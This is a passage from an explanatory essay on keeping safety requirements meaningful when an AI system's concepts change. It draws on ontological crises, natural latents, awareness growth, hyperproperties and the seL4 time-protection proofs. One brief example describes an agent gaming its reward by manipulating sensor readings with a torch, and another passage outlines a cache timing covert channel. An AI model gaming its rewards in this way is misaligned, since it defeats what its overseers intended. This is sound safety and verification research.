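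A false axiom can also produce a definition. If the makers accepted that everyone standing within a metre of the road, and nobody else, is about to step out, they could define the term from positions. But their theory would misclassify the phone reader. A proof that a concept is definable is therefore useful only to the extent that the underlying theory is accurate.

In some cases one observation is enough to settle a definition. Van Benthem describes a theory stating only that a term *P* applies either to exactly the things that *L* applies to or to exactly the things that it doesn't. This theory gives *P* two candidate definitions but doesn't determine which is right. Similarly, the makers of an upgraded robot might know that one of its internal signals is on either for exactly the people who are about to step out or for exactly those who are not. Checking one person would show them which,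 and they could then define "about to step out" in terms of the signal.

The makers can also lose a definition without anyone introducing a new concept. If an upgraded robot discovers that its braking rate varies with the road surface, the makers have to give up the axiom that made "stopping distance" definable.

Even when the theory is as complete as possible, whether a new concept can be defined in the old vocabulary can depend on the concept. Andréka and Németi follow what happens as mathematicians add operations to a language for the whole numbers. A language with only "the next number" cannot define addition, because it could then also define the even numbers as those of the form *y* + *y*, which it can't. A language with only addition cannot define multiplication, because the procedure that decides every statement about addition would then also decide every statement about addition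 and multiplication together, which no procedure does.

Unlike the previous two concepts, exponentiation doesn't need a new basic term. With addition and multiplication, a single number can encode a sequence of numbers by means of remainders. "2⁵ = 32" then means that there is a sequence that starts at 1, doubles at each step and reaches 32 after five steps. The same method defines every function that a computer can calculate, including those nobody has thought of yet.

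## Whether old requirements keep their meaning when concepts change

The new vocabulary may be able to express the old requirements even if the old vocabulary can't define the new concepts. Suppose the delivery robot's old vision module counts the people at the kerb, and an upgraded module separately counts those watching the road and those looking elsewhere. Adding the two numbers gives the old count, so a rule like "slow down if more than two people are at the kerb" carries over exactly. But the old vocabulary can't define either group, because a total of three doesn't determine how many of the three are watching the road.

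*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translations of this kind. In its framework, an ontology describes each situation with a list of numbers, one per feature. A linear ontology translation calculates each feature of one ontology as a weighted sum of the features of another, and the results must be correct in every situation. In the kerb example, both weights are 1.

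Goguen and Burstall's satisfaction condition preserves the meaning of old requirements when they are translated exactly between formal languages, but someone must first match the old terms with new ones. Finding a match is harder when the upgraded system has learned its own model of the world, and sometimes no exact match exists.

### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to approximately match the states of an agent's old model with those of a new one. The programmers understand the old states and have given each one a value. The agent then adopts a more accurate model with different states that have no values yet. De Blanc matches a new state to an old one if the same actions have similar results in both and the agent's sensors give similar readings.

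The method has five steps:

1. Write down both models. For each state, a model gives the probability of every next state after each action, and the probability of every sensor reading.
2. Choose a map φ from new states to old ones, and a second map ψ from old states to new ones. Either map can divide a state among several others, with a probability for each.
3. Use each model to simulate the other. Start from a new state, translate it with φ, take an action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. Compare this with what the new model predicts. Then do the same starting from an old state, and compare the sensor readings too.
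4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as possible. De Blanc measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

In symbols, if *U* gives the value of each old state *o*, the value of a new state *s* is

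*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*),

where the sum covers all the old states.

Suppose the robot's old model of a garden path has two positions, the gate (worth 0) and the door (worth 1). The robot can step forward or back. Its light sensor reads "bright" 10 per cent of the time at the gate and 90 per cent at the door. The robot then learns that the path has a third position, halfway along, where the sensor reads "bright" 50 per cent of the time.

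The best map sends the new gate to the old gate, the new door to the old door, and "halfway" to each of them with probability 0.5. If it sent "halfway" to the door alone, the old model would predict "bright" 90 per cent of the time, which is too often. An even split predicts 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is right. The robot's actions give no reason to prefer either end, because one step forward from halfway reaches the door and one step back reaches the gate. "Halfway" therefore gets a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

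The two models can't match perfectly, because the robot gets from the gate to the door in one step in the old model and two in the new one. The map back to the new model is therefore a compromise that sends the old door to the new door with probability about 0.63 and to "halfway" with probability about 0.37.

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that an agent believes has four positions but turns out to have five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the middle position mapped about equally to the two old positions between the ends. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

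A value of 0.5 for "halfway" is reasonable if the robot is choosing where to go. It's less helpful if the old requirement was "leave the parcel at the door", since a verifier has to accept or reject a parcel left halfway. The method shows the makers which new state is doubtful, but they still have to decide what the requirement means in that state.

### Limits of matching by behaviour

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation when the models are large. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior maps, depending on where it started. The method also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, so it doesn't apply as it stands to an upgrade that adds a camera.

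A deeper problem is that people may value two states differently even when the states behave identically. Suppose the old model distinguishes a genuine parcel from a perfect counterfeit, but the robot's sensors give the same readings for both and its actions affect both in the same way. If the new model has two corresponding states, a map that swaps them will score as well as the correct one. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of the states, so his method cannot choose between the two maps. The makers would need to add a designation identifying which new state is the genuine parcel.

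Averaging can also give values that nobody intended. Suppose a robot values going as far as possible along a street with positions 0 to 9, and an upgrade divides the same street into positions 0 to 99. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the robot gains nothing by moving from 20 to 29, then gains a full unit by moving to 30. Its makers would probably have preferred a steady increase. A probabilistic map can smooth out the jumps, but matching the models doesn't determine how smooth the values should be.

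Sometimes a system doesn't need the search, because the discovery that changes its model also shows how the two models are related. A robot that finds the halfway position by measuring the path already knows where the gate and the door are. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could define a family of possible models in advance and translate the values into all of them before switching the agent on. People could then inspect the translations, but only for models the programmers had thought to include.

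The programmers could avoid translation by assigning values to sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may try to manipulate them. A robot rewarded for "bright" readings could get its reward at the gate by switching on a torch.

### Natural latents

De Blanc's method compares two particular models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model, even if nobody has seen that model. They study latents, which are variables that a model uses to explain observations but that are not directly observed. A coin's bias is a latent because you see only the flips.

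Call the robot's makers Alice and the upgraded system Bob. Both of them predict two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from either observation alone: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

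The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe the molecules in two separate regions of a container, you can estimate the temperature accurately from either region. Once you know the temperature, the details of one region give you almost no information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Either observation alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, so it contains only information that the two observations share. Bob's latent captures all of that information, because the observations are independent once you know his latent.

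They also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent meets the mediation condition, and she wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also a function of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

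The guarantee lets the makers recover an old concept from the new system's concepts, so they can restate an old requirement. They can't rely on it to define the new concepts in old terms, because Bob's latent may contain information that Alice's lacks. Translation works both ways only if both latents are natural.

To illustrate the difference, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Before the flips, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Alice's concept is "mostly heads in the first batch", and Bob's is the exact bias. Bob's concept meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent once you know the bias. Alice's approximately meets the redundancy condition, because the second batch almost always has the same majority as the first. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average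 of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair.

By their theorem, somebody who knows the bias has at most about twice that uncertainty, or 0.12 bits. So you can nearly always work out "mostly heads" from the bias, but not the bias from "mostly heads", because most batches are mostly heads whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. "Mostly heads" translates even though it doesn't make the two batches independent and so isn't a natural latent. This direction of the theorem requires only redundancy from Alice's concept and mediation from Bob's.

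"Obstacle" might be a redundant concept for the robot. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner can each detect a bollard, and the upgraded system has latents that explain why the two sensors agree. Those latents would then determine whether a bollard is there, so the requirement never to touch a bollard would have a counterpart in the new terms. The theorem gives no method for finding that counterpart inside a neural network, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

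Other requirements use concepts that are much less redundant. No single observation would show whether the robot misled a customer, for example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that "misled" has a counterpart in the new system's terms.

### When the upgrade predicts differently

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂. This is a demanding assumption for an upgrade, since better predictions are often the reason to upgrade.

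Suppose the old robot has moisture sensors on its front and rear wheels, and in its model the two always agree. "Wet road" is a redundant concept in that model, because either sensor is enough to determine it. The upgraded robot learns that rain is patchy and that the sensors disagree 10 per cent of the time. The old requirement "slow down on a wet road" could now apply when the front sensor detects water, when either sensor does, or only when both do. All three interpretations match the old requirement whenever the sensors agree, and the old model gives no reason to prefer any of them.

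Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but its error bounds don't cover disagreement between the two systems' predictions. If the upgrade changes the robot's predictions about pedestrians but not about parked vans, though, the guarantee can still apply to concepts that concern parked vans. The makers can check this by comparing the predictions of the two systems. An upgrade that only makes the robot plan faster might pass the check everywhere. If an upgrade improves the robot's predictions, the guarantee fails in the situations where they improved, which may be the ones that most need a safety requirement.

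### New possibilities and old probabilities

An upgrade can also affect a requirement by adding possibilities that the old system did not represent. This matters most for requirements that limit a probability, such as the upper limits on the probability of harm in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Philosophers and economists who study how people should respond to new possibilities call this change "awareness growth".

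Suppose something is blocking the robot's route. The robot's old model allows two causes, a parked vehicle with probability 4/5 and roadworks with probability 1/5. An upgrade might be a refinement, which splits an old possibility, for example by dividing parked vehicles into cars and vans, or an expansion, which adds a possibility the old model left out, such as a fallen tree.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and keeps the ratios between the old ones. If P is the probability before the change and P⁺ the probability after it, then for old possibilities *A* and *B*,

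P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

If the fallen tree gets a probability of 0.2, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8. The parked vehicle gets 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64 and roadworks get 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16, so their ratio is still four to one. If the upgrade instead only splits parked vehicles into cars and vans, cars and vans together keep the original 4/5 and roadworks stay at 1/5.

The rule does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get, as Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. The ratio would also stay at four to one if the fallen tree got a probability of 0.01 or 0.5.

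Even if the robot follows the rule, an upgrade can change what an old requirement allows. Suppose the makers let the robot wait at a blockage only if the probability of roadworks is below 0.18. Before the upgrade the probability is 0.2, so the robot has to turn back. Afterwards it is 0.16, so the robot may wait, although nobody has learned anything about roadworks. The upgrade doesn't change what is allowed by a requirement that compares old possibilities, such as "wait only if a parked vehicle is at least three times as likely as roadworks".

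The rule is plausible if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give examples where it does have a bearing. In one, you are wondering whether a cinema's foreign-language film will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. This change seems reasonable, but it breaks the rule. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general principle for deciding which old beliefs to leave alone, because new possibilities can change how people understand the relations between the old ones.

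### The other tenant and the other tails

Steele and Stefánsson also offer a restricted rule, which keeps the old ratio between two possibilities only if the new ones don't favour either over the other. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, presents two cases that pose problems for the original rule and the restricted one.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear somebody singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that the flat might have another tenant. In the second case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The table shows a natural response to each case when the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2.

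| | Singer in the shower | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| After | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Ratio that stays the same | landlord to Bob | heads to tails |
| Ratio that changes | landlord to any tenant | heads to lion |

The original rule fails in both cases. At first, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability. The rule requires them to stay equal, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge a probability of zero.

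The restricted rule gives the right answer about the singer but the wrong one about the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule keeps them equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, they get 0.4 each, which means you give a coin you know to be fair only a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. Mahtani points out that the two cases have the same logical form, so no rule that depends only on form can get both right.

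Mahtani's explanation is that you already had attitudes to possibilities you had never consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised to discover another tenant in what looked like shared accommodation, but astonished to discover one in the small flat of two close friends who had never mentioned anyone else. Such attitudes could explain the difference. But Mahtani allows that the explanation may not cover radically new concepts, which an upgraded AI system may introduce.

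Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to repair reverse Bayesianism by dividing awareness growth into two stages. You first decide which new propositions are the same as old ones, and only then assign probabilities. A version of reverse Bayesianism that starts from the first decision can handle cases like Mahtani's. Roussos doesn't settle how people should make that decision, but proposes that they change their earlier reasoning as little as possible.

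The makers of a robot would face the same decision about their requirements. Suppose the robot is required to give way to pedestrians, and its old model contains nobody in a wheelchair, so "pedestrian" and "person on foot" apply to the same people. An upgrade then adds wheelchair users to the model. The robot has to give way to them if the makers match the old term with "person using the pavement", but not if they match it with "person on foot". The old model and its probabilities fit both choices equally well, so the makers have to go back to the designation of "pedestrian", or to their reasons for writing the requirement.

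### How much the old probabilities constrain the new ones

Some philosophers doubt that old probabilities should have much influence. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives an example in which you know nothing about a friend's politics, so you assign a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Since you still have no evidence, you might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, as you would have done if you had known about them all from the start. The probability that your friend is a liberal has then risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and your friend is now twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, where before the two were equally likely.

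Pettigrew then takes six arguments for the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they lead to different conclusions. Some support no constraint on the new probabilities, others support a modest one, and others support one that Pettigrew finds implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that rationality restricts responses to awareness growth much less than it restricts responses to evidence.

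Such freedom would be risky in an acceptance test. Suppose a verifier has no evidence about a delivery and assigns 1/2 each to "collision" and "no collision". If an upgrade's vocabulary divides "no collision" into nine kinds of successful delivery, and the verifier again spreads its probability evenly, the probability of a collision falls to 1/10. The upgrade would look five times safer only because it describes success in more detail. Reverse Bayesianism prevents this by keeping the probability of "collision" at 1/2. The makers may therefore want to impose the rule on refinements even if rationality doesn't require it, and change the old ratios only when somebody can give a reason.

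Schipper raises a different doubt by asking why anyone should trust the old ratios once the possibilities behind them have turned out to be incomplete. In Schipper's model, an agent considers several sets of probabilities and uses the one it thinks most likely to be right. Suppose it has 90 per cent confidence in a set that makes two events equally likely, and 10 per cent in a set that makes the first twice as likely as the second. After its awareness grows, the first set has ten possible extensions, with 9 per cent each. The other set has only one, which keeps the full 10 per cent and is now the most likely, so the agent switches to it and treats the first event as twice as likely. Every extension obeys reverse Bayesianism, but the agent as a whole appears to break it. This happens only because the agent uses one set and ignores the rest. An agent that averaged over all of them would give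 the first event a probability of about 0.52 both before and after.

### Whether all awareness growth is refinement

Expansion reduces the old probabilities to make room for something new. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that this never has to happen, because every case of awareness growth is a refinement. In de Canson's example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and considers two possibilities, "novel" and "poems". Those don't cover every possibility, so standard Bayesianism requires a third, "other". When the person learns about short stories, "other" splits into "stories" and a smaller "other", while "novel" and "poems" don't change.

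In the blocked-route example, the old model would have started with probabilities of 0.64 for a parked vehicle, 0.16 for roadworks and 0.2 for "other". The upgrade might move 0.12 from "other" to the new concept of fallen trees, leaving "other" with 0.08. Roadworks stay at 0.16, so the requirement with the 0.18 limit gives the same verdict before and after the upgrade.

Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to "other" without knowing what it contains. de Canson replies that people can know a good deal about it. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that some theory nobody has thought of will replace the current ones. de Canson adds that probabilities for familiar possibilities can be just as hard to assign. This is a good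 reply to the claim that "other" is uniquely defective, but it doesn't give the robot's makers a probability to use. If they had set "other" at 0.01 and the upgrade showed that fallen trees cause a fifth of all blockages, they would have to revise the old probabilities anyway.

Treating all awareness growth as refinement also doesn't guarantee that the old probability ratios are preserved. The cinema example is a refinement, but the probability of a thriller still changes. De Canson's account covers how to represent the possibilities and leaves open how to divide probability among them.

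The most useful part of the proposal for a specification may be "other", because the old vocabulary can already express it. The makers could require the robot to stop and call for help whenever a blockage is neither a parked vehicle nor roadworks. That rule covers fallen trees before anyone has thought of them, and it keeps its meaning when an upgrade adds a term for them. But it is stricter than necessary, so it would sometimes stop the robot when it could safely drive on, for example at a drifting plastic bag.

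## How formal methods met concepts their languages lacked

The delivery robot is a made-up example, but engineers have had the same problem with real specification languages, including in two well-documented cases from computer security. In the first, the standard logics for specifying programs could not express a basic requirement about secrets. In the second, a team proved that an operating-system kernel kept secrets, but their model of the hardware had no term for how long anything took.

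### Noninterference

In the early 1980s, many models of computer security were too loose to settle whether a given system was secure. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a precise requirement called noninterference, which holds when nothing done by users who handle secrets affects what ordinary users see.

To test this, take any sequence of commands *w* and delete every command that came from someone handling secrets, which leaves a shorter sequence *w*⁻. Each ordinary user *u* must see the same output either way:

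output(*w*, *u*) = output(*w*⁻, *u*).

Suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and only people who handle secrets can create, edit or delete it. The system must then always report to *u* that the file doesn't exist, whatever those people have done with it.

Goguen and Meseguer could write this in ordinary mathematics, but engineers could not write it in the temporal logics they used to specify programs. A well-known example is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes a trace, which is the sequence of states in one run of a program. The formula G(request → F reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply, where G stands for "at every moment" and F for "now or later". A program satisfies a formula if every one of its traces does.

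### Why no rule about single runs is enough

This example uses programs that hold one secret bit and output one bit. The pair (0, 1) denotes a run with secret 0 and output 1.

| Program | Possible runs | Keeps the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | Yes |
| Always outputs 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Yes |
| Outputs the secret | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | No |

No rule about single runs can accept exactly the programs that keep the secret. Such a rule would have to accept the program that always outputs 0, so it would allow the runs (0, 0) and (1, 0). It would also have to accept the program that always outputs 1, so it would allow (0, 1) and (1, 1). Since it would then allow every run in the table, it would also accept the program that outputs its secret.

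LTL lacked a way to compare two runs, not a basic term like "about to step out". Its formulas could already mention the secret and the output. A stronger logic of single runs has the same limit. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) gives the example of QPTL, which extends LTL and can express far more about each run but still cannot compare one with another.

This limit matters for upgrades. Suppose a delivery robot may enter a garden by either the left or the right gate on any visit, whether or not the customer is home. An upgraded robot always goes left if the customer is home and right if not, so burglars can tell from the gate whether the house is empty. Yet every run of the upgraded robot is one that the old robot could have produced. Any test that only compares visible runs with the permitted ones, as Abadi and Lamport's method does, will therefore accept the upgrade.

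### Hyperproperties and HyperLTL

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider credit John McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of whole sets of traces. They developed this into a general theory, which they first presented in 2008. In LTL, a requirement defines a set of acceptable traces, and a system passes if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system passes if its complete set of traces is one of those sets.

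Like secrecy, a limit on average response time applies to a system's runs taken together. Suppose the limit is one second, and nine of a system's ten possible runs take half a second while the other takes five seconds. The average is 0.95 seconds, so the system meets the limit. If all ten runs took five seconds, it would fail. Whether a five-second run is acceptable therefore depends on the other runs.

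Old requirements carry over exactly. If *P* is a set of acceptable traces, the hyperproperty that contains every subset of *P* accepts the same systems as before. Clarkson and Schneider didn't provide a logic for writing hyperproperties, however. That came six years later, when Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for every run" and "for some run" to LTL. One of its formulas, in a simplified version, is

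∀π ∀π′ [(*l*_π ↔ *l*_π′) → G(*o*_π ↔ *o*_π′)].

Here *l* is the public input and *o* is the output. For any two runs π and π′, if the public inputs match, the outputs match at every moment. The program that outputs its secret fails this condition because its runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have different outputs.

This formula is stricter than necessary, since it also rejects a program that outputs a random bit and leaks nothing. A more tolerant requirement is that for any two runs, some third run combines the secret of one with the public behaviour of the other. The old robot meets this requirement, because every combination of "home or out" with "left or right" can occur. The upgraded robot doesn't, because it never goes right when the customer is home.

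The extra expressive power made formulas harder to check. Clarkson and colleagues described their prototype checker as impractical for real-world programs. Each switch between "for every" and "some" in a formula adds another exponential to the computation needed to check it. *OmegaHyper* (2026) reports that only one existing tool, AutoHyper, can in principle check every HyperLTL formula, although most published test problems contain at most one switch. No procedure can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether any system could satisfy it, although such a procedure exists for LTL.

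HyperLTL soon turned out to have gaps of its own. It cannot express the requirement that all runs finish by some shared deadline, an example given by Finkbeiner in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023). If run 1 finishes after one step, run 2 after two steps, and so on forever, every run finishes but there is no deadline that they all meet. HyperLTL also cannot express everything that logics of knowledge can, and *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) restates the earlier result that those logics cannot express everything HyperLTL can.

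A stronger logic called HyperQPTL covers both shared deadlines and knowledge, and a procedure can still check it. Some requirements need a still stronger logic. One is common knowledge, where everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. According to *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026), even a restricted logic that can express common knowledge is undecidable in general. Clarkson and Schneider believed that second-order logic could express every hyperproperty. If so, one fixed language would have been enough from the start, but second-order logic has no complete set of proof rules.

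### Running two copies of the program

Engineers could also check many of these requirements without a new logic. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) presented the method four years before the word "hyperproperty" appeared. The method runs two copies of a program side by side and treats them as one program. Each run of the combined program contains two runs of the original, so a rule about single runs can compare them.

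For the programs in the table, the rule is that both copies always give the same output. If a program outputs its secret, it fails, because the outputs differ when one copy holds 0 and the other holds 1. If the program always outputs 0, the copies agree whatever secrets they hold.

The method can be more accurate than older ones. In notes on *Secure information flow by self composition*, Reid mentions a program that sets its output to the secret and then immediately sets it to 0. Methods that track secrets by labelling variables reject this program, although its final output reveals nothing. Comparing two copies of the program gives the right answer, but Reid adds that no procedure can always carry out the comparison.

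Copies are enough when a requirement uses only "for every run", however many runs it compares, but the more tolerant requirement also requires a third run, which may not be among the copies. Finkbeiner describes a workaround in which the verifier looks for a strategy that builds the third run step by step. The strategy sometimes depends on what the other runs will do later, and prophecy variables, which Abadi and Lamport used for a similar purpose, can supply that information.

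Self-composition is good evidence that a language can do more than its designers expected. LTL gained no new grammar, and engineers changed only the system they gave the verifier. But they already had to understand that secrecy involves two runs, because nothing in LTL would have prompted them to add a second copy of it. Self-composition came 22 years after noninterference, and HyperLTL came 32 years after it. In the meantime, people who needed to check for leaks relied on special-purpose methods.

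Comparing runs doesn't reveal a leak that the description of each run omits. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 1 from a secret number until it reaches 0. It outputs nothing, so it satisfies the HyperLTL formula above. But the number of loops equals the secret, so anyone who can time the program can estimate the secret.

### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its code matches an abstract description of what it should do, which had taken about 25 person-years. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, built on this in 2013 with a proof about information flow. They proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a form of noninterference between partitions, which are groups of programs that take turns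 on the processor. This took 21 months and about 51 person-months.

While writing the proof, the team discovered leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own reference might learn whether a program in another partition still has one. The team closed this leak by requiring each such reference to have a spare copy that no program can delete.

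The team also found possible leaks through details that the abstract description left out. Where the C code used such a detail to make a choice, the description allowed several outcomes. If a program could detect which outcome occurred, the proof failed, because the choice might depend on a secret. The team spent about 23 person-months adding detail to the description until programs could no longer detect any such choice.

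This kind of discovery is possible only if the omitted detail affects something the model includes. Murray and colleagues imagine a new processor with extra registers (small stores of data) that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

The model likewise left out how long an instruction takes, though it included the timer that ends each partition's turn. Murray and colleagues acknowledged this and listed known timing leaks in seL4, including some through shared caches. They thought nobody could fully remove such leaks on ordinary hardware, and recommended other methods for limiting them.

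### Caches and Spectre

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose a program called the Trojan wants to send a secret bit to another program, the spy, and the kernel gives them no memory in common. They can still communicate in three steps:

1. The spy fills the cache by reading its own data.
2. If the bit is 1, the Trojan reads enough of its own data to push the spy's data out of the cache. If the bit is 0, it does nothing.
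3. The spy reads its data again and times how long this takes. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

The kernel permits all these reads. The spy's memory and registers are the same before the timed read whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the two situations are a Padoa pair. They agree on everything the 2013 model describes about the spy but differ in how long the read will take.

Researchers had known about timing channels for decades, but Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, made them urgent. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start work before the prediction is confirmed. An attacker can provoke a wrong prediction that makes innocent code read a secret. The processor discards the result, but the cache has already changed, and the attacker can detect the change by timing. Heiser, Murray and Klein point out in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*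 that this turns harmless code into a Trojan.

According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the seL4 verification had "no concept of time" and so could make no claims about timing channels. The seL4 model left out time because it followed the instruction set, the interface between software and hardware. The instruction set specifies what each instruction does but deliberately omits how long it takes, so that manufacturers can make chips faster without breaking programs.

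### Adding time to the model

In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory, and built a version of seL4 that did so. It gives each partition its own share of the large caches. Whenever it switches partitions, it also resets the small caches and other hidden state, then waits until a fixed time before continuing. Tests on Arm and x86 processors showed that this worked except for some hidden processor state that software could not reset.

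Heiser and colleagues found that proving time protection works doesn't require predicting exactly how long each instruction takes, which nobody outside the manufacturers can do. Let *s* be all the hidden state that affects the spy's speed, and let *f*(*s*) be the time the spy's next step takes. Nobody knows *f*, but if *s* is the same whatever the Trojan has done, then *f*(*s*) is the same too. The team therefore only has to prove that the kernel has separated or reset the hidden state, which is much closer to what they had already proved about memory.

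Formal methods needed new basic terms to describe timing channels. In 2023, Sison, Buckley and colleagues introduced three in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*: state that the kernel can reset, state that it can divide between partitions, and a clock. The clock is necessary because resetting the caches can take longer after the Trojan has been active. If a reset takes between 4 and 9 microseconds, for example, the kernel can hide the difference by always waiting until 10 have passed.

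The team also had to rewrite the requirement. The 2013 version allowed any partition that may send messages to another to reveal to it everything the sender can observe. Once the model includes caches, the same wording also permits leaks through them, which makes the requirement weaker. For example, if a web browser may send data to an encryption program, the old rule would also let the browser signal to that program through the cache. Sison and colleagues' version specifies which state a sender may reveal and when.

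### What happened to the old proofs

The 2013 theorem still holds for the channels it covers, which *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes as storage channels through the state the kernel knows about. But building on the old proofs was much harder than one might expect given that the theorem still holds.

The team first planned to extend the kernel's abstract description with a record of every memory address the kernel touches. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that this record changed in more than 125 places, but many existing proofs assumed that nothing changed. After the team repaired some proofs, more than 685 breakages remained.

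This is consistent with Goguen and Burstall's result that old theorems survive the addition of new terms, because that result applies only to statements that keep their old meaning. Suppose a proof relied on the statement "this operation leaves the state unchanged". If "the state" now includes a record of touched addresses, the statement becomes a stronger claim, which may be false.

The team now uses a rule that keeps the kernel's references within a fixed set of addresses, so the description doesn't need a record that keeps changing. In September 2026 they were still proving that the abstract description obeys this rule and working on the connection to the C code.

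Communication between partitions can also leak information. Suppose one program may send data to another through shared memory, but nothing may flow back. When the receiver reads the data, it can push other data out of the cache, and the sender can detect this by timing. Copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents the leak, but adds about 19 to 34 per cent overhead per page of data. The team is building a faster version with new hardware and has not yet verified it.

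### The contract with the hardware

The proofs depend on promises from hardware makers that the instruction set does not include. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, identifies three features that processors have lacked:

- an instruction that resets all the hidden state inside a processor core
- a reliable way to wait until a fixed time
- large caches that the kernel can divide flexibly and reset one part at a time.

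Cheshire, an experimental platform based on the open RISC-V instruction set, now has all three. On older hardware, the kernel had to imitate a reset by loading chosen data into the cache. Sison's group found this infeasible to verify without knowing exactly how each cache decides what to discard. To make the system easier to specify, the engineers changed the hardware as well as the specification language.

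Under this contract, Heiser and colleagues assume that the reset and partitioning mechanisms cover all the hidden state that affects timing, a weakness that a proof cannot remove. If a chip's makers leave a buffer off the list of that state, the proof will still succeed, but the buffer may leak. Heiser and colleagues also left out leaks between processor cores that compete for the same connection to memory, because the available hardware had no good way to prevent them.

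### Outrun and then extended

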